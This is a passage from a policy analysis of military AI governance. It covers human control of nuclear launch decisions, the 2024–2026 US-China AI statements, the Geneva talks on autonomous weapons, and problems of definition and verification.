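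Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet dead hand as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. That is plausible, since better submarine tracking most threatens states with few submarines. But the precedent is incomplete, because the Soviet military wanted automation and still left the last step to people.

### What Biden and Xi agreed in 2024

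On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop the technology prudently. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons. The commitment is a sentence in each government's summary of the meeting rather than a treaty, and it has no definitions, inspections or penalties.

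Other nuclear states have made similar promises, which vary in how much of the process they cover. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects them.

| Government | What it has promised or supported |
|---|---|
| United States (2022, reaffirmed in May 2026) | A human in the loop for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
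| Britain and France (2022, jointly with the United States) | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| China (2025) | Humans take ultimate responsibility, and the relevant weapons stay under human control |
| Russia (2026) | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role, with strict oversight by the top leadership |
| India (2026) | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control |
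| Pakistan | Supports meaningful human control over nuclear use and urges every nuclear state to endorse it |

The list includes no promise from Israel or North Korea.

The American, British and French promises are broader than the Lima statement because they include the word "informing". Suppose warning software detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. If leaders put the chance of an attack on an ordinary day at one in a million, an alarm is only about 9 per cent likely to be real, but if they put it at one in a thousand during a crisis, the likelihood rises to 99 per cent. A president who launched in response would have kept full control of the decision, as the Lima statement requires, while relying on software and on a guess about the rival's intentions.

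A false report can also come from outside the warning system. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Washington and Beijing came close to war in spring 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, because of an intelligence report that AI had produced and that was false.

*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. Some of Kimball's reasons, such as automation bias and lists of options that leave out creative solutions, also apply to the models in the simulated crises. Another reason is that AI-guided conventional weapons could hit nuclear sites and provoke a nuclear response. Kimball writes that India made such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan, though India has denied targeting a nuclear facility and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear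 weapons.

Even the Soviet dead hand might comply with the Lima statement. Commanders had to switch it on and officers had to fire the rockets, so people controlled the decision in some sense, but those officers would have known very little about what was happening above them. Agreeing on what counts as control would be hard. In a 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia supported human control of weapons but opposed using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because, it said, international law does not clearly define it. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear states were holding no talks as of July 2026 on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

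Verification would be even harder. Inspectors would need access to a state's nuclear command system, which the state would probably be less willing to show a rival than anything else. Even if they found no automatic mode, engineers could install one after they left.

### Why the nuclear promise came first

The talks that preceded the Lima pledge suggest that little else was possible. Biden and Xi discussed AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their officials met in Switzerland in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability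 as "a trap". This is one side's account, but the suspicion is understandable because Washington was already restricting China's access to advanced chips.

A promise about nuclear decisions avoids this problem because the two states give up almost nothing by making it. Neither president wants a machine to take over the most important power of the office, and neither state has to give up a weapon, a chip or a warhead. In the earlier model, a promise could work without enforcement when neither side wanted to move first alone. Nuclear launch is probably an even easier case, since a secure state gains little from automating it whatever its rival does. This also makes the promise less impressive, because both governments would probably have kept people in charge without it. The promise would face a harder test if either government lost confidence in its submarines.

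Wider limits on military AI would require real sacrifices. They would also be hard to agree on, according to War on the Rocks, because cheating is hard to detect, states do not want to reveal what their systems can do, and nobody knows how large the future advantages will be. On warheads, China has long argued that the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each, should make deep cuts before it accepts any limits, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

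### From Washington to Shenzhen

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but the administration showed little interest until spring 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model then revived the idea of an emergency channel. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold government talks on AI.

In written statements during Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

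None of this limits any weapon, and Trump was openly reluctant to go further. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said that the United States led by at least a year and that China wanted "to stop our progress". Sullivan had said that Chinese officials suspected American proposals were meant to stop China's progress.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and also held a summit there with Vladimir Putin. Reports of an agreement on military AI come from officials' remarks afterwards, and the written record contains much less detail.

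| Statement | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries will hold an AI dialogue and set up an incident channel (September) | Both governments | Written and agreed |
| A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and the three countries will discuss nuclear risks (19 November) | Joint declaration with Russia | Written and agreed, with no mention of AI |
| The two countries should ensure that AI always stays under human control (19 November) | Chinese account of Xi's remarks | Written by one side, as a proposal |
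| The United States and China will create "joint guardrails" (20 November) | Trump, to reporters | Spoken, without details |
| Humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (20 November) | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on CNBC | Spoken |

Bessent's claim is the most important one for military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement he described. Xinhua's Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), refers to AI in general and mentions neither weapons nor an agreement on them. Bessent may have accurately described a private conversation, but neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

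Bessent also described the agreement in two ways that would have very different effects. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Read literally, this would rule out a ship's gun that fires at drones by itself, which Directive 3000.09 allows. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. That would allow the gun, and even a fleet of drones that chose its own targets, as long as a general had ordered the operation. Both armed forces presumably do something close to this narrower version already.

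The three-power declaration is no firmer, because it repeats a principle about nuclear war that the nuclear powers had stated before and sets no date for the promised dialogue. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three countries, but the declaration does not include one.

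The incident channel may prove to be the most useful result. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. If a runaway program entered a Chinese warning network, for example, an early American call might keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack.

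Such arrangements have lasted without a means of enforcement. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 helped them avoid miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and Barack Obama used the link in 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. But states can easily drop such arrangements. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

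Kimball's proposals come closer to addressing the problem of submarine tracking than a hotline, which would not make submarines harder to find. The most relevant proposal is that nuclear states move away from plans for immediate retaliation. A state that trusts its submarines to survive an attack could do this alone, and would then have more time to find out whether an alarm was false. A state that thinks its rival can track its submarines would be giving up an option it expects to need. Better tracking could therefore make this safeguard hardest to adopt where it is most useful.

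## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

While Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, diplomats in Geneva were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The diplomats met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. It works by consensus, so any one party can block a proposal.

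The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to spend two more years on an "instrument" covering autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether it will be legally binding.

### Twelve years of talks

Governments first discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014, at informal meetings, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts. At one early session, Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed talks on a new treaty, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon. The review conference of December 2021 again ended without opening treaty negotiations, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’*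 (2021).

In 2023 the parties gave the group the more definite task of writing the "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft and revised it for two years. The group met formally for only ten days a year. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to negotiate a binding treaty by 2026. By March 2026 the chair expected states to miss that deadline, according to ThePrint.

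Support for a treaty grew in the meantime. In September 2025, 42 states considered the draft ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A year later, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) put the number at 76. Seventy of them were parties to the convention. That is a majority of the parties, but under the consensus rule they cannot overrule a state that objects.

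### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report on the night of 4 September. The following week, In den Bosch summarised it at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text is not binding. It describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and confirms that the laws of war apply to it. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks comply with those laws, and lists ways to reduce risk over a weapon's lifetime. It also affirms that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

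The draft was stronger than the final version. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on late changes. The final version leaves out the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and any mention of predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also refers only to the laws of war instead of all international law, which excludes human rights law. Norway regretted losing a rule that a person must authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets. Without such a rule, a drone sent to attack tanks could switch to lorries if it found no tanks.

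Some cuts were made for procedural reasons. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch said he had removed one paragraph because both "shall" and "should" posed problems. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

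Russia and the United States both accepted a text requiring human judgement, which still matters. But Russia said that each state should choose its own form of control. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated that the wording on human judgement sets no new legal standard and does not require constant human control over a weapon. The wording is therefore about as open to interpretation as "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09.

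### The week in November

Before the review conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted the negotiations finished within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reported that the United States proposed five years. On the first day, Russia objected to the presence of observers such as the European Union. Its objection pushed the talks into informal sessions.

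About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the parties had settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports the verb as "elaborate". The experts will work through 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, Anews reported. The recommendation will also need consensus.

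| | What it wanted | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Several more years of expert work, and national guidelines instead of binding rules | States need to clarify how existing law applies, and the technology is changing quickly |
| **Russia** | Further discussion only | Existing law is enough, and autonomous weapons could reduce harm |
| **Israel** | Further discussion, and changes to a definition it found too broad | The convention is the best forum, and the agreed elements do not commit anyone to a treaty |
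| **China** | A mandate acceptable to all | Rules for new technologies should keep developing within the convention |
| **Treaty supporters** | A protocol banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest | A decade of discussion is enough, and separate national rules could undermine the law |
| **Red Cross** | Bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people | Users cannot reliably foresee the effects, and machines should not make life-and-death decisions |

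At the September meeting, the Red Cross delegate argued that the experts had finished their job and that states should not simply give them the same mandate again. Panama suggested that if states did repeat the old mandate, they should cut the meetings to five days a year.

Diplomats mostly blamed Russia for the weak result. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian, they said Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith while American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept. But the consensus rule lets a single open opponent stop a treaty, so others who dislike the treaty can avoid objecting openly. If Russia had given way, the United States would have had to accept the negotiations or block them itself.

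China's position is less clear. The Guardian listed it among the states open to a new protocol, but in a 2018 paper for the group, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly. A weapon had to meet several conditions, including that nobody could stop it after launch and that it learned in ways people did not expect. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so China could accept a ban on it and still build almost everything it plans to.

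The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block a resolution. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee, the First Committee, backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, Anews reported. That is far more than the roughly 100 that wanted binding rules in Geneva, partly because an "instrument" need not be binding. Support in the committee was also high in 2024, at 161 states, and in 2025, at 156. The 2025 text included a warning about "an emerging arms race", according to Stop Killer Robots. The United States voted for the resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025, after a change of president.

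### Did technology outpace diplomacy?

"Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said when the conference ended. The dates partly support him.

| Period | Talks | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | The convention enters into force | The United States fields Patriot missiles and the Phalanx ship's gun, which can detect and fire at incoming threats by themselves |
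| 2014–2016 | Informal meetings, then an expert group | China shows 67 drones flying in unison |
| 2019–2021 | Guiding principles, then a failed attempt to start negotiations | A UN panel reports that drones able to attack without an operator hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, though whether they did so autonomously is disputed |
| 2023 | Mandate to write "elements" | Terminal guidance appears in Ukraine |
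| 2024–2025 | Drafting | Ukraine reportedly tests drones that choose their own targets, and Russia's V2U enters combat |
| 2026 | Agreed elements, then two more years of work | A Russian drone sent to choose its own target kills three people in Zaporizhzhia |

While the experts were drafting, drones that choose their own targets went from reported tests to combat. The rapid change in technology also made drafting harder. The United States said states had long been unable to agree on a definition partly because the technology kept changing.

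But governments had about ten years between the first meeting and the reported Ukrainian test. Opponents of a treaty had taken their position before the war made cheap attack drones common, and Russia, Israel and the United States still held it in 2026. Governments also chose to meet for ten days a year. If slow procedure had been the main obstacle, the opponents could have asked for a faster timetable in November, but Russia spent much of the week delaying and the United States asked for five years.

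The main reason there is no treaty is that some leading powers did not want one. As the technology advanced during their delay, a ban became harder to achieve, because armies would now have to give up weapons they have bought or tested. The technology also created support for limits. The number of states ready to negotiate nearly doubled in the year after V2U drones without modems appeared in Ukraine, although lobbying and the approaching deadline may explain much of that.

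The reason leading powers refused is less clear. In the prisoner's dilemma between Arland and Besk, each state fields its weapon early but would prefer a deal in which neither does. A protocol agreed at the Geneva talks would have been such a deal, binding both Russia and the United States. Their refusal could mean that each wants these weapons whatever the other has, in which case rivalry is not the main problem. It could also mean that neither trusts the other to comply. Russia praised the weapons' advantages in its September statement and did not mention cheating, which fits the first explanation. The Pentagon said in its April doctrine that adversaries' progress may force the United States to adopt full autonomy, which fits the second.

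### Blinding lasers and landmines

The convention has banned a new weapon before armies used it widely. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already marketing one. The US Army was developing another, but the Pentagon cancelled it that October. The protocol does not provide for inspections, yet no army is known to have fielded such a weapon on a large scale since.

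States that accepted the ban on blinding lasers gave up very little. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept their laser range-finders, target markers and dazzlers. Blinding an enemy soldier was also of little use because a rifle could already stop him. Armed forces would give up much more under a broad ban on autonomous weapons, because autonomy lets a drone keep operating despite jamming and can help a ship defend itself against fast missiles.

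Landmines were more useful, and the parties, who had to decide by consensus, failed to ban them. In May 1996 they only tightened the rules on anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside those talks. They finished the text in September 1997 after less than three weeks of formal negotiation in Oslo, and 122 states signed it that December. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join. Members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the ban also influenced some states that had not joined. The United States hardly used such mines after 1991.

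That influence weakened when the threat grew. Russia has used mines heavily in Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States sent Ukraine some of its own. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty, citing the danger from Russia. Their decision looks structural by the counterfactual test. Finland's restraint did not reduce Russia's stock of mines, but a ban that Russia also obeyed would have removed much of Finland's reason to leave.

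### Where to draw the line

The description adopted in September covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In den Bosch recorded that the phrase "is capable of" applies to the whole description. A drone with a target-finding mode would therefore seem to count even when a pilot is steering it. The group rejected proposals to base the description on a weapon's intended purpose or main function. The 1995 protocol on laser weapons, by contrast, depends on what the makers designed a laser to do.

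In den Bosch also explained how far an officer can delegate, drawing the line roughly where Directive 3000.09 does. Officers who send drones to attack a particular formation, such as six trucks at a crossroads, have chosen the targets themselves, but officers who name only a type of target leave the choice to the software. On this reading, the description doesn't cover most of Ukraine's drones with terminal guidance, but it does cover the Russian Molniya sent to the petrol station.

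The description also covers much older weapons. In a 2024 submission, the United States said its own similar definition was meant to describe systems such as the Phalanx gun, which navies had used for decades "without controversy". So governments cannot use the description alone to decide what to ban. Most treaty supporters want a two-tier approach that bans some autonomous weapons and limits the rest. The Red Cross would ban those that target people and allow the others to attack only objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). A drone could then find and attack tanks by itself, but not civilian lorries carrying ammunition.

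In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to any yes-or-no definition, arguing that autonomy is a matter of degree and depends on both the technology and how people use it. This is a good argument for limits on time, area and target type, but a weaker one against a treaty, because laws often draw lines across things that vary by degree, as speed limits do. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, points out that states began negotiating the cluster munitions ban before agreeing on a definition.

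### How to check compliance

Verification is the harder problem, because a drone whose pilot picks the targets may have the same camera, computer and explosive as one that picks its own. As with nuclear command systems, the owner could also change the software after inspectors leave. A definition based on capability makes verification even harder, since an update could give thousands of ordinary drones a banned ability overnight.

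The landmine ban does not rely on routine inspections either, but a mine leaves evidence that it was a mine. A wound from an autonomous drone looks the same as one from a piloted drone. To tell them apart, investigators must find the drone's computer, as Ukrainian specialists did after the strike in Zaporizhzhia, and they can read it only if its owner left it readable.

How well this would work depends on the scale of the fighting. Suppose a state breaks a ban in 2 per cent of its drone attacks, and investigators recover a readable computer from 5 per cent of the wrecks. After 1,000 attacks, the state would have committed 20 violations, and investigators would have a 64 per cent chance of proving at least one. After 10,000, proof would be almost certain. These figures are invented, and a careful state could encrypt its computers, but the example suggests that outsiders could catch a large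 offender during a long war. They could not learn before a war whether a rival's unused weapons complied, which is the question most likely to worry a government deciding what to buy.

Tamper-resistant records would help. Each weapon could log who launched it, what instructions they gave and how the software chose its target, and a state accused of an unlawful attack could show the log to investigators. The records would not reveal secret stockpiles, and a guilty state could refuse to hand over its logs. "Traceability" was also among the words removed from the text in September, so supporters will have to get it restored before 2028.

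### A treaty outside the convention

Stop Killer Robots (2026) set out ways to proceed if consensus failed, and the coalition has named the General Assembly as a possible forum. Supporters could start negotiations there by majority vote, or gather willing states as Canada did. In September several governments, including South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned against moving the talks out of the convention. Singapore argued that binding rules would hardly be effective unless states with significant capabilities joined.

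Singapore is right about rivalry between the great powers. A treaty joined mainly by states without such weapons would not make an American fleet less likely to clash with a Chinese one. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons shows the danger of leaving out the states that have the weapons, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty made outside the Geneva talks could still prevent some harm. It could stop members from making or selling weapons that target people, or supplying parts for them, and it could embarrass other states that used them. The landmine ban did much of this before the threat from Russia grew.

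A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have less influence at first. Drones already cause most of the deaths in Ukraine, and the countries that manufacture them have orders to protect. The Guardian named Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, although France had said in September that it could accept negotiations. Two more years of talks in Geneva could persuade some of them to support a treaty. But opponents could use those years to buy more weapons, so supporters would do well to decide in advance what result in 2028 would make them leave the talks.

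### Voluntary promises

Governments have found voluntary texts easier to write. The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them.

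The United States launched its own political declaration on military AI in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. Endorsing states promised to review weapons for legality, test them properly, train their users and keep the ability to switch the weapons off. China and Russia did not join. The commitments closely resembled existing American policy, so the United States had to change little at first. They also did not prevent it from later cutting its weapons-testing office.

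These texts do cover software that helps officers choose targets, which the Geneva talks leave out. Maven, for example, is not a weapon under the September description, so even a strong protocol would not have applied to the strike on the school in Minab. The declaration deals with military AI more generally, so its promises on testing and training are relevant to such software, although no outside body checks whether a state keeps them.

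### Rules for encounters between machines

States could also reduce the danger without limiting what anyone builds, by adopting confidence-building measures, which give rivals information or rules of conduct that make a clash less likely. Partly for this reason, the United States proposed in September that governments voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons. Such an exchange could show how seriously a rival takes its legal reviews, but an officer who sees an unknown drone approaching needs information or rules that can be used immediately.

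The CNAS report on AI and international stability proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The 1972 agreement required American and Soviet crews to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and avoid simulated attacks, and the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. A version for autonomous systems could set minimum distances, require uncrewed vessels to broadcast what they are, and reserve a radio signal that means "turn back". It could also require a state to explain quickly whether a shot was ordered or caused by a fault.

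Intent is the main uncertainty in such encounters. In 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. Because the drone had carried no crew, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he said would have killed about 150 people. If an uncrewed American ship had fired first, Iran would have had to guess whether anyone in Washington had ordered it to.

Unlike a ban, these rules concern behaviour that a rival can see. Radar can show whether a drone has come within 30 kilometres, without anyone inspecting its software. Neither side loses much by keeping its distance in peacetime, so the incentives are closer to those of a stag hunt, where a believable promise can be enough for cooperation. The United States and China could begin with the rules they agreed in 2014 for encounters between their ships and aircraft, which they wrote for human crews.

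An incident agreement would not protect anyone once a war had begun, because drones are then supposed to approach the enemy. A government could also pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction, and its rival might accept that excuse once or twice before it stopped believing such explanations. The lie would be harder to tell if either navy agreed to share the drone's records.
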